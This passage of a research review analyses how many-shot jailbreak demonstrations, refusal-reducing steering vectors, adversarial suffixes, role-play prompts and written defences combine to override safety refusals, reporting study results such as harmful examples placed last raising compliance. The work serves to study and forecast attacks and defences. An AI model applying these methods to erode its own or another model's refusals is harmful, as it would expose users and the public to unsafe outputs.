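None of this settles what happens with demonstrations of unsafe answers. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) reasonably argues that controlled tasks show a trained model can approximate Bayesian prediction, but not that it does so for every prompt in ordinary language. Rewording the demonstrations should weaken the rise considerably if copying drives it, but should matter less if the model is inferring what kind of assistant it is. A curve measured with only one set of demonstrations can't distinguish between these explanations.

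### Averaging over unequal prompts

Most published curves are averages over many requests, and an average can follow a smooth law that no single request follows. The clearest analysis of this concerns repeated attempts rather than repeated examples. Earlier studies sent the same requests to a model repeatedly and found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts, *k*. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this is puzzling, because if one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially.

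This happens because *p* varies between requests. If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is close to a power law with an exponent of 1. After 9 attempts, 10% of requests still haven't succeeded, and after 99 attempts 1% haven't. A request with *p* = 0.5 would have only a 0.2% chance of failing 9 times in a row, so almost all the remaining failures come from the few requests with a tiny *p*.

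Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent *b* appears exactly when the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Data from attacks on several models with 159 harmful requests fitted this account. Llama 3 8B was the one exception to the power law, as its average fell faster than any power law. This also fitted the account, because every request had succeeded against Llama 3 8B within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the fall.

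The argument applies only partly to shots. Attempts are independent draws from one unchanged prompt, so each request's curve must be exponential. Each new shot changes the prompt, and no theorem determines the shape of a single request's curve. Schaeffer and colleagues also take the logarithm of an average rate, whereas Anil and colleagues average the logarithms. A mixture of exponentials could still produce Anil and colleagues' power law, but only if each request's NLL fell exponentially with the number of shots, and did so very slowly for enough requests.

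The general warning fully applies here, as an invented example shows. Four requests start with log-odds of −6. Each demonstration adds a fixed amount to a request's log-odds, but that amount differs between requests, so the requests cross over at 4, 16, 64 and 256 demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Request A | Request B | Request C | Request D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 13% |
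| 16 | 100% | 50% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 38% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.1% | 63% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 88% |

The average rises gradually, by about 25 points for every fourfold increase in demonstrations, while each request switches abruptly. The log-odds of the average rise by 0.12 per demonstration between 4 and 16 demonstrations but by only 0.007 between 64 and 256, even though no individual request has slowed down. Claude 2.0's slowdown on deceptive requests could have the same cause, but we can't tell from the average alone.

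A recent study of AI agents shows how smooth an average can be. In *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), five models each worked for 12 hours on 134 long tasks. Progress on single tasks included long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the average over all the tasks followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time almost perfectly, and the fit improved as the researchers averaged over more tasks. Even so, the average couldn't identify the formula. Four different S-shaped curves had errors between 0.390 and 0.404 points on a 100-point scale. (The score was each agent's best so far, which can't go down, so part of the smoothness was built in.)

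### Making a forecast

An evaluator who wants to predict an override should start with log-probabilities, preferably those of short answers, and then sample full answers at a few prompt lengths to see how log-probability relates to actual compliance. Since order can matter, the evaluator should test several random orders of the same demonstrations and report the spread between them as well as the average, because an attacker can choose the most effective order.

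The next step is to fit the formulas on short prompts only and test them on longer ones, because a good fit to the whole curve is little evidence that a formula forecasts well, as the comparison on real models shows. How far the forecast extends beyond the fitted range also matters. *EdgeBench* forecast hours 6.5 to 12 from the first 6.5 with an error below one point, but this less than doubled the range. Someone who fits up to 16 demonstrations to forecast the result at 256 is extending the range sixteenfold, and should test the method over a similar increase before relying on it.

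Fitting several formulas, each over more than one range, also helps, because a ceiling that changes with the fitting range is not a usable forecast. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives an example from another kind of curve, in which performance levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 hours of computing predicted a ceiling of 1.0, but one fitted from 5,000 hours onward predicted 0.74. An S-shaped curve predicted about 0.65 with either range. S-shaped curves are still not the safe choice for short prompts, where Arora and colleagues' logistic law did worse than the power law, probably because the data stopped before the curve had bent.

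Where possible, the evaluator should fit each request separately and then combine the forecasts. In the invented example, the average of 13% after four demonstrations hides one request that already has a 50% chance of an unsafe answer. Requests with no unsafe answers in the samples should not be dropped or counted as having a rate of zero. For repeated attempts, Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution of success rates that places such requests between zero and the smallest rate the sample could detect. On simulated data, this recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the usual relative error. The same approach could work for N\*, by estimating how many demonstrations it takes for the first 1% of requests to cross over and how many for half of them, but it would need to be tested separately.

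The forecast should come with an error in log-odds. Arora and colleagues calculated theirs on raw probabilities, which gives most of the weight to the top of the curve. On that scale, predicting a rate of 0.01% when the true rate is 1% barely counts as an error. The forecast for N\* itself should often be a wide range. With only the two measurements from the start, 1% and 2%, that range would have to run from about 30 demonstrations to at least 370.

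Arora and colleagues compared four formulas, each of which predicts change in only one direction as shots are added, so none can describe a reversal like Gemini 3.1 Pro's. They also found that many models deteriorated near the end of their context window, and they left the last tenth of the window out of their fits. Only tests on prompts as long as the ones that cause concern would reveal a reversal or deterioration of this kind.

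## Do demonstrations, steering vectors and other prompts add up?

On yes-or-no questions about personality, Bigelow and colleagues found that demonstrations and steering each add their own amount to the log-odds of an unwanted answer, and that a formula with four fitted numbers closely describes their combined effect. Other combinations add up less neatly. An attack that works strongly on its own can add little to a long prompt, and the same three example refusals can strengthen one written defence and weaken another.

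### Building a steering vector

A steering vector starts from two sets of text that differ in one trait, such as harmful and harmless requests. The experimenter runs the model on every text and records the activations at one layer, often at the last token. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

d = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

When the model runs on a new prompt, the experimenter replaces its activations *v* at that layer with *v* + m·d. The steering magnitude, m, sets how far the activations move, and a negative m moves them away from the trait.

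Suppose a model had only two activations per layer, which averaged (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it. Then d is (2, 0), and steering with m = 0.5 adds 1 to the first activation and leaves the second unchanged. The arithmetic is the same for real vectors, which have thousands of entries.

Bigelow and colleagues tried steering at every second layer of each model and found that it worked best at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B. Steering at most other layers had no clear effect.

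### Why steering should add a constant

The argument depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores a concept as a direction in its activations. If that is right, a weighted sum of the activations gives the log-odds that the concept applies:

log-odds = w·v + constant

Here w·v means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Steering replaces *v* with *v* + m·d, which gives

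log-odds = w·v + constant + m·(w·d)

The new term doesn't contain *v*, so it has the same value for every prompt. If we write *a* for w·d, steering adds a·m to the log-odds. In the two-number example, if the weights are also (2, 0), *a* is 4 and steering with m = 0.5 adds 2. Bigelow and colleagues fit *a* to the data because a difference of averages only approximates the true direction of a concept.

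They describe steering as a change in the model's prior because the shift it causes doesn't depend on the prompt. But a constant shift isn't enough to show that the prior changed, because one more independent cue of fixed strength would also add a constant to the sum.

The derivation also assumes that the directions for different concepts are at right angles to each other. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports a counterexample, in which steering a model towards sadness also changed how strongly it represented anger. The contributions still add up when directions overlap like this, because m·(w·d) is a constant whatever the angle between w and d. But steering for an apparently unrelated trait could also shift a model's tendency to refuse.

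### Adding the demonstrations

For demonstrations, Bigelow and colleagues begin with a simple likelihood. Each example that fits the unwanted persona counts against the rival hypothesis by a fixed amount, so N examples would provide N times the evidence of one. Real models learn more slowly than that, so the researchers let each further shot count for less. If the *n*th shot contributes A·n^(−δ), the total is approximately

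A·(1 + 2^(−δ) + … + N^(−δ)) ≈ γN^(1−δ), where γ = A/(1−δ)

The discount exponent, δ, is 0 if every shot counts equally. With δ = 0.5, four times as many shots provide only twice as much evidence. Adding the prior and the steering term gives the full belief-dynamics model:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−δ)

The crossover point is the number of shots that brings this sum to zero:

N\* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−δ))

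If a·m + b is already positive, the unwanted answer is more likely than not without any demonstrations. (These formulas follow the usual convention, in which higher log-odds mean a more likely behaviour. One intermediate equation in the paper has signs that don't match it.)

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5. The log-odds are then −4 plus the square root of N, so the crossover is at 16 shots. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds moves the crossover to 9 shots, and steering that subtracts 1 moves it to 25.

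| Shots | Steering worth −1 | No steering | Steering worth +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 12% | 27% |
| 9 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 25 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 64 | 95% | 98% | 99% |

The same steering changes the rate by 3 percentage points at zero shots and by 23 at 16 shots, although it adds the same amount to the log-odds in both cases. Someone who measured only percentages could wrongly conclude that demonstrations make a model more sensitive to steering.

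The crossover also depends heavily on the discount δ. If δ were 0.75, the three crossover points would be 625, 256 and 81 instead of 25, 16 and 9. A forecaster who gets the prior right but δ somewhat wrong can miss the crossover by a factor of ten or more.

Bigelow and colleagues cite the power law measured by Anil and colleagues to justify the discount, but their belief-dynamics formula doesn't produce that law. Once an answer is very likely, its NLL is approximately e raised to minus the log-odds, so the NLL eventually falls faster than any power law. In the example, the NLL is 0.69 at 16 shots and 0.018 at 64. A power law through those two points gives about 0.0005 at 256 shots, whereas the belief-dynamics formula gives 0.000006. The probability is above 99.9% in both cases, so the difference hardly affects a forecast of the crossover, but tests with very long prompts could show which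 formula is more accurate.

### How well the formula fits

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and five sets of persona questions on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Bigelow and colleagues tried 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 shots, and fitted the formula to results at 29 steering strengths. For each of the 725 combinations, they averaged the probability of the unwanted answer over 100 randomly chosen prompts.

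They then held out the results for two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the held-out results. The table gives the correlations between predictions and measurements.

| Model | All combinations | Crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation over all combinations was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. It was 0.96 in a task where Llama-3.1-8B had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news. For traits the model was already inclined to express, the correlation fell to 0.87. These models all date from 2024, and the researchers have not published the same test on a recent frontier model.

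The correlations are weaker evidence that the formula can forecast. When Bigelow and colleagues predicted one group of steering strengths, they had already fitted the formula to every prompt length at the strengths on either side. They never fitted it to short prompts and then predicted long ones, as an evaluator would need to. Correlations also miss systematic error, since forecasts of N\* that were always double the true value would correlate perfectly with it. And many of the 725 values were close to 100%, where most S-shaped curves would fit well. The researchers gave these values less weight when fitting, but the correlations don't show how large the errors were at low rates.

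A stricter test, like the one with sight and touch, would measure *a* with steering alone and γ and δ with demonstrations alone, then use those values to predict the results when both are combined. Bigelow and colleagues instead fitted all four numbers together. Their γ therefore combines how informative a demonstration is with how heavily the model weights it, and they did not vary how reliable the demonstrations were.

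Using yes-or-no questions also makes the formula more likely to fit. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified language model in which steering adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the prompt. Steering therefore shifts the log-odds between any two tokens, such as "Yes" and "No", by the same amount for every prompt. This isn't guaranteed for a trait that the model can express through many different words. The trait's probability still follows an S-shaped curve in the analysis, but the curve's horizontal scale depends on the prompt. Harmful free-text answers can also be worded in many ways, and Bigelow and colleagues didn't test any.

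Two other studies suggest alternatives to the fixed prior, *b*. Kowalyshyn and colleagues used the same discounted sum, without steering, for their experiment with words on a grid or ring. They made *b* lower for more complicated hypotheses, a step towards calculating the prior instead of fitting it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that new evidence changes how much the prior counts. Its formula multiplies the prior log-odds by a factor that depends on the model and the subject, and equals 1 for an exact Bayesian. With a factor of 0.75, the prior of −4 would become −3 as soon as evidence arrived, and the crossover would come at 9 shots instead of 16. A refusal rate measured without added context would then overestimate how much evidence it takes to override the model's refusals.

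### When steering stops working

The formula holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, it worked between about −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two personas. With much stronger steering, the probability of the unwanted answer moved towards 50%, even when the prompt contained many demonstrations. A purely additive model would predict almost 100% for strong steering towards the persona. Log-odds near zero therefore don't always indicate a crossover, because a model that has stopped processing the question also splits its probability evenly between "Yes" and "No".

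Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain why some kind of breakdown is inevitable when steering is strong enough. Transformers rescale their activations before computing token scores. Once the steering vector is much larger than everything else, rescaling leaves only its direction, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. The researchers confirmed in experiments on eleven models that the effect of steering levels off. They suggest searching for a useful steering strength only below the point where the output becomes degenerate.

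In the paper's analysis, even a small amount of steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The damage grows with the square of the steering strength, so doubling weak steering roughly quadruples the damage. The measured damage followed this pattern when steering was near zero, then levelled off as steering increased.

Individual words behave less simply than traits. As steering increases, most words related to the target trait become more likely and then less likely, because the few words whose scores rise fastest take probability from the rest. For example, suppose each unit of steering adds 1 to word A's score, 2 to word B's and nothing to most other words' scores. If A starts at 2% and B at 0.02%, then A reaches about 41% after four units but falls back to 3% after eight, when B has 97%. An experimenter who tracks the NLL of one prewritten answer could see it rise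 for this reason and wrongly conclude that the model had become less likely to show the trait.

For whole traits, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and had another model judge whether the trait was present. Plotted against steering strength, the share of responses showing the trait mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The exceptions occurred at strengths where the most likely next token was sometimes a punctuation mark, which produced meaningless text.

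*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost straight dose-response lines when steering Llama-3.1-8B towards moral concerns. A linear fit explained over 97% of the variation for care, fairness and sanctity. This is consistent with the S-shaped curve, which is nearly straight in the middle. Between 27% and 73%, a logistic curve stays within one percentage point of a straight line.

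Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect of steering on phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The model may not represent the personas as directions, or the method may have failed to find those directions. The researchers expected a vector built from prompts with several demonstrations to capture a persona better than one built from a single question. But when they compared vectors of equal length, the ones built from several demonstrations had a weaker effect, and the researchers could not explain why.

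### From chat to agents

If the contributions add up, a new context should shift the steering curve sideways without changing its shape. If the context adds *c* to the log-odds and each unit of steering adds *a*, then it takes *c/a* fewer units of steering to reach any given rate, whether 10%, 50% or 90%.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested this with vectors that increase or reduce refusal, running the same requests in ordinary chat and in an agent setup, where the model also reads instructions for using tools and works over several turns. The table gives the steering strength at the midpoint of each curve. The units differ between models, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

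| Model | Aim of steering | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | More refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | More refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | More refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 |

The agent setup made Qwen2.5-7B much easier to steer in both directions. The same vector brought refusal halfway down at only about a third of the strength needed in chat. If the agent setup had only made the model less likely to refuse, steering it towards refusal should have become harder.

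In all five cases where Pinto compared the two, a sideways shift of the curve described the effect of changing the context better than a vertical stretch did. This fell to four of the five when he excluded the strongest doses. But the shapes of the curves were not quite identical. Llama's curve moved by 1.25 units at the 10% response level and by 0.78 at the 90% level, and three of the five curves clearly moved by different amounts in their lower and upper parts. Simple addition is therefore a good approximation of how context and steering combine.

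Earlier work had summarised the change with a single ratio, the effect of steering in an agent divided by its effect in chat. Pinto shows that this ratio depends on steering strength. For Qwen2.5-7B steered towards refusal, it fell from 10 at one strength to 0.8 at another. The ratio has to vary when one curve is shifted sideways from the other, because one starts to rise first and both end up at about the same height. A claim that some context "doubles" the effect of an attack has the same weakness if the effect was measured at only one prompt length.

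Pinto's results also show how a fitted curve can reverse a finding. When OLMo-2-7B acted as an agent, steering raised the response to almost 100% at a strength of 30, but by 43 the output was incoherent and the response had dropped to zero. The fitted curve put the midpoint at this collapse, which suggested that the model needed 20 more units of steering as an agent than in chat. The measured points actually crossed the halfway level about 3.6 units earlier as an agent than in chat. Pinto excluded this case from his conclusions.

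He preregistered a method for predicting the size of each shift from other measurements, but it failed on new data. So even where the effects of steering and context roughly add up, an evaluator has to measure how much each new context contributes.

### Averages and individual prompts

Steering often pushes individual prompts the wrong way, which a constant shift would not do. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested vectors that increased the target behaviour on average. Depending on how the researchers built the vectors, 29% to 43% of the test questions moved in the opposite direction. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, the figure was about half.

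These results don't necessarily conflict with the belief-dynamics model's close fit, because the model describes averages over 100 prompts. If steering added 2 to the log-odds on two thirds of the questions and subtracted 1 on the rest, the average shift would be +1. A formula could fit this average well without predicting which requests were about to cross over. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their model fits averages better than raw data.

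In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied why steering is unreliable, using 36 sets of two-choice questions and Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model. The steering vector is the average difference in activations between the two examples in each training pair. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions across pairs, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. Vectors trained with differently worded prompts pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

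*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) examines the same question with more measures, including the ratio of the average difference to the spread within each set. This kind of check is useful before a forecast because it needs only the training activations.

Some of steering's apparent success may also be unrelated to the trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier findings that spurious biases explain much of steering's effect on individual inputs, and that steering towards some concepts produces the opposite behaviour. The balanced persona questions guard against one such bias, a general preference for "Yes".

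### Combined attacks

Attackers can also combine demonstrations with other kinds of attack. Anil and colleagues tried two such combinations on Claude 2.0 in 2024. In both, they added a second attack to each demonstration in a many-shot prompt.

The first attack set two instructions in a prompt against each other, so that following one made refusal harder. Combined with demonstrations about illegal or regulated goods, it raised the rate of harmful answers at every prompt length. Additivity also requires the increase in log-odds to be the same at every length, which is a much stronger condition. The experiment can't isolate the second attack's contribution because the researchers changed every demonstration, which may have raised γ by making each one more persuasive, as well as adding a fixed amount to the prior.

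The second attack was an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that an algorithm optimises to make a compliant answer more likely. It greatly increased the probability of harmful answers when the prompt had no demonstrations. Its effect was much smaller in longer prompts, so it did not add a fixed amount to the log-odds.

Anil and colleagues suspect that the suffix works only at a particular position in the prompt, and that adding demonstrations moved it. If so, the suffix lost strength in the longer prompts, and we can learn little from the result about how the model combines cues that keep their strength. They also note in the conference version of their paper that they tested only one way of combining the two attacks. They suggest that someone could optimise a suffix for use with demonstrations.

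Role-play prompts also usually combine several cues. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a better way to separate them. The researchers divide each prompt into a persona, a fictional scenario and a set of rules for the answer, then test all eight ways of including or omitting these parts. They keep the request and the wording of the remaining parts the same, so they can check whether adding the persona has the same effect with and without the scenario.

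The comparison should use log-odds. If the persona raises compliance from 1% to 3% on its own and from 30% to 56% when the scenario is also present, it adds about 1.1 to the log-odds both times, so the persona and scenario don't interact on that scale.

### Defences written into the prompt

A developer can also add text that makes refusal more likely. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences on Claude 2.0, using prompts with 205 demonstrations of deceptive behaviour. Without a defence, these prompts succeeded 61% of the time. Placing examples of refusals before the attack reduced the success rate only to 54%, while placing written warnings before and after it reduced the rate to 2%. The refusals lowered the log-odds of success by 0.3 and the warnings by 4.3.

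The weak effect of the refusals is roughly what we would expect if each refusal cancelled one harmful example. Suppose the prior log-odds were −6, the discount exponent was 0.5, and the 205 demonstrations had brought the rate to 61%. Ten refusals would then lower the rate only to about 57%, and it would take about 28 to lower it to 50%, so a developer would need many refusals to offset a long attack.

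The warnings may have worked in one of two ways, which lead to different forecasts. They may have lowered the prior by 4.3, in which case enough further demonstrations would still overcome them. With the same invented numbers, the crossover would move from about 180 demonstrations to about 530. Or, by identifying the demonstrations as an attack, the warnings may have led the model to discount them. The crossover would then move to about 1,700, or never occur if the model ignored the demonstrations completely. Both explanations give 2% at 205 demonstrations, so only measurements at several lengths could distinguish between them. Anil and colleagues report a similar pattern for shorter prompts, but do not settle how much the warnings would interfere with legitimate requests.

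In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a system prompt combined with three demonstrations as a defence against six known attacks on open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The system prompt gave the model either the role of a safe assistant or the task of producing safe responses. The demonstrations showed either ordinary questions and answers or refusals of harmful requests.

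The role system prompt alone cut Qwen3-8B's rate of unsafe answers under attack from 24.4% to 1.2%, and the task system prompt alone cut it to 6.9%. If the effects of prompts and refusals add up, three refusals should change the log-odds of an unsafe answer by the same amount under either prompt. The table gives the rates of unsafe answers on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and the changes in log-odds.

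| Model | Role prompt | Role prompt and refusals | Change in log-odds | Task prompt | Task prompt and refusals | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 5.1% | 1.2% | −1.5 | 4.0% | 7.4% | +0.7 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 5.4% | 0.9% | −1.8 | 3.5% | 17.1% | +1.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.5% | 2.3% | −0.7 | 7.3% | 7.2% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 3.1% | +1.0 | 6.9% | 17.6% | +1.1 |
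| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 9.2% | 22.4% | +1.0 | 22.6% | 38.5% | +0.8 |

The refusals made Qwen3-8B less safe under both prompts. The rate rose by 1.9 percentage points under one and 10.7 under the other, but the two increases were nearly equal in log-odds. The two changes were also similar with reasoning turned on. The same refusals made Pangu and the older Qwen model safer under the role prompt but less safe under the task prompt, so the refusals can't have made a single fixed contribution under both prompts.

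Wang and colleagues argue that safe examples reinforce a role, while any extra text draws attention away from a task instruction. The results with ordinary examples fit this only partly. Under the task prompt, these examples raised Qwen-7B-Chat's unsafe rate from 3.5% to 24.7% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 6.9% to 2.2%. The attention explanation may also be incomplete, because Wang and colleagues inferred it from the safety rates and earlier work without measuring attention in these models.

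Another possibility is that the demonstrations affect some attacks more than others. Each figure in the table averages six attacks, and without a defence, Pangu's unsafe rate ranged from 1.5% for the weakest to 36.9% for the strongest. If the role prompt stops some attacks and the task prompt stops others, the same demonstrations could be acting on a different mix of remaining attacks with each prompt. Separate results for each attack would test this. The study also didn't test demonstrations alone, so we can't use the separate effects of the demonstrations and the system prompt to predict their combined effect and check whether they add up.

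The evidence for adding demonstrations to role prompts is weaker than the headline result suggests. Wang and colleagues report that refusal demonstrations improved safety by an average of 2.2 percentage points under the role prompt and reduced it by 8.7 points under the task prompt. The first average leaves out Qwen3-8B with reasoning, and the second includes it. Averaged over all five models, refusal demonstrations reduced safety under the role prompt by 0.9 points. Averaged across the study's four benchmarks, both refusal demonstrations and ordinary examples also slightly reduced safety under the role prompt.

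## What does the model take the context to be evidence of?

The same three refusals made Qwen-7B-Chat safer under one system prompt and less safe under another, so an example has no fixed value as evidence. Changing either of the two hypotheses being compared can change the size of the example's Bayes factor or reverse its direction.

Suppose the context includes an example in which a user asks for a recipe and the assistant supplies one. An assistant that answers everything and one that answers only safe requests would both do this, so the Bayes factor between those two hypotheses is 1. But the same example favours the hypothesis "this is an ordinary conversation" over "people in this conversation ask for dangerous things".

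Bigelow and colleagues treat examples as evidence about a latent concept, such as a personality, that the model infers from the prompt. The researchers picked one personality for each prompt and made every example illustrate it, which left little doubt about the concept. Mixed prompts show how much the results depend on this consistency.

### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

Dai and Patel, in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, filled a prompt with examples of an assistant helpfully answering both harmful and harmless requests. After the examples, they asked one of 1,404 harmful test questions. They ran each question twice, with different random examples each time, and a judge model classified each answer as a refusal or as compliance.

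They set out three hypotheses about what determines the compliance rate:

- **Total count.** The model learns that "the assistant complies", so harmless and harmful examples count equally and only their total matters.
- **Harmful count.** The model already answers harmless questions, so examples of that tell it nothing new. Only the number of harmful examples matters.
- **Joint count.** Both numbers matter. Harmless examples may raise compliance with harmful requests (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

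To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel fixed the total number of examples, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the share that were harmful. Compliance generally rose with that share in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Google's Gemma-4-31B, which rules out the hypothesis for those models. Compliance hardly changed in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. Dai and Patel reject the hypothesis for that model too, but when the harmless examples were rewritten versions of the harmful ones, the differences in compliance were not significant at any length.

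To separate the other two hypotheses, they fixed the number of harmful examples, *N*ₕ, at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones, *N*_b, and fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁·ln(*N*ₕ + 1) + β₂·ln(*N*_b + 1)

β₂ is zero if only the harmful examples matter, negative if harmless examples dilute their effect, and positive if harmless examples amplify it. The fourth column below converts each β₂ into the effect of adding 32 harmless examples to a prompt that had none.

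| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | Change in the odds of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.18 | −46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.20 | −50% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.01 (not significant) | −4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.03 | +12% |

If Gemma would otherwise comply half the time, 32 harmless examples would lower its compliance rate to about 33%. OLMo's results are consistent with the harmful-count hypothesis, although an earlier OLMo checkpoint showed amplification.

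An override forecast based on the number of harmful examples alone can even get the direction wrong. Dai and Patel gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts with 64 examples and compared its compliance with the rate for an empty prompt:

| Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Change in compliance | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | −10.5 points | −0.5 |
| 32 | 32 | +7.0 points | +0.3 |
| 48 | 16 | +17.0 points | +0.7 |

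The first prompt contained 16 harmful examples and left the model safer than no examples at all.

Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples make a harmful answer less likely because they reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. To check whether topic or length could explain the effect instead, they drew the harmless examples from three sources: general chat, safe requests that sound unsafe, and harmful requests rewritten to be harmless, which kept the original sentence structure and had similar lengths. The pattern was much the same with all three, so neither topic nor length accounts for it.

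Averaging is harder to rule out. If β₁ and β₂ were equal and opposite, the odds would depend only on the ratio of harmful to harmless examples, as they might if attention averaged over the examples instead of adding up what each one implies. A negative β₂ is compatible with both persona inference and averaging. Zhang and colleagues also report that in newer models, including GPT-5.4, compliance rises with the share of harmful examples, and they describe harmless examples as counter-evidence. But at a fixed total, a larger share also means more harmful examples, so this doesn't show that the harmless ones reduce compliance.

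### Order

Dai and Patel used 32 examples of each kind and changed only their order. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, just before the test question. It was lower when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Putting the harmful examples last rather than first raised compliance by 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Compliance again barely changed for GPT-OSS-20B.

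The power law, the Bayesian scaling law and the belief-dynamics model all treat shots as interchangeable, so all three predict a difference of zero. They can still fit prompts in which every example is harmful. Suppose the shot *k* places before the question counts for A·k^(−δ). Then *N* identical shots contribute the same total as in the belief-dynamics model, where each further shot counts for less. Prompts with only one kind of example therefore can't show whether later shots add less or distant shots fade. In a mixed prompt, the harmful examples should work best at the start if later shots add less, and at the end if distant shots fade. Dai and Patel's results favour the explanation that distant shots fade.

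The effect could be large. With δ = 0.5, the half of a 64-shot prompt nearest the question carries 68% of the weight. Thirty-two harmful examples followed by 32 harmless ones would then count for as much as about nine harmful examples placed right before the question. Harmful examples would carry 50% of the weight if the two kinds alternated, 40% if the harmful ones were in the middle, and 32% if they were at the start. This order matches the measured ranking, except that Dai and Patel found almost no difference between the middle and the start.

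Recency matters most when harmful examples are scarce, at least for Gemma. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Gemma complied 51.1% of the time when the harmful ones came last and between 22% and 32% in the other orders. Llama, however, complied slightly more often when the 16 harmful examples came first (19.7%) than when the order was random (15.8%), which the fading influence of earlier examples would not explain on its own.

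When every example is harmful, shuffling only replaces one harmful example with another, and *PANDAS* (2025) reports that successful many-shot attacks still work after shuffling. Curves measured on such prompts therefore can't show whether the position of harmful examples matters. To apply such a curve to a real conversation, where most turns are harmless, a forecaster needs to know where the worrying turns are as well as how many there are.

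### Format

To see when models copy the format of the examples, Dai and Patel began every example answer with the same phrase and checked whether the model's own answer began with it too.

Llama-3.1-8B used a neutral opening phrase in 86.9% of its refusals, so it had learned the format and still declined. Gemma-4-31B dropped the format when it refused. It used an opening phrase that signalled willingness in 0.1% of refusals, compared with 52.1% of compliant answers. Dai and Patel interpret this to mean that refusal in Gemma overrides everything the examples taught, while in Llama the format and the decision to comply are separate.

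Kim and colleagues found that the NLL of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell steadily as they added demonstrations, while the rate of successful attacks stayed near zero over most of the range. This may be because the model copied the demonstrations' format, though Kim and colleagues point out that NLL also tends to fall with longer prompts. Gemma has the reverse problem, because the form of its refusals doesn't show how close it is to complying.

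The willing phrase also had opposite effects on compliance, raising it by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo and lowering it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. The phrase may have led Gemma to treat the examples as contrived, which would be consistent with causal inference, or it may simply not have matched how Gemma normally begins a compliant answer. Dai and Patel mention both possibilities but tested neither.

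### Examples from a single topic

Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that harmful demonstrations on many topics carried over to a topic none of them covered, while demonstrations on one narrow topic did not.

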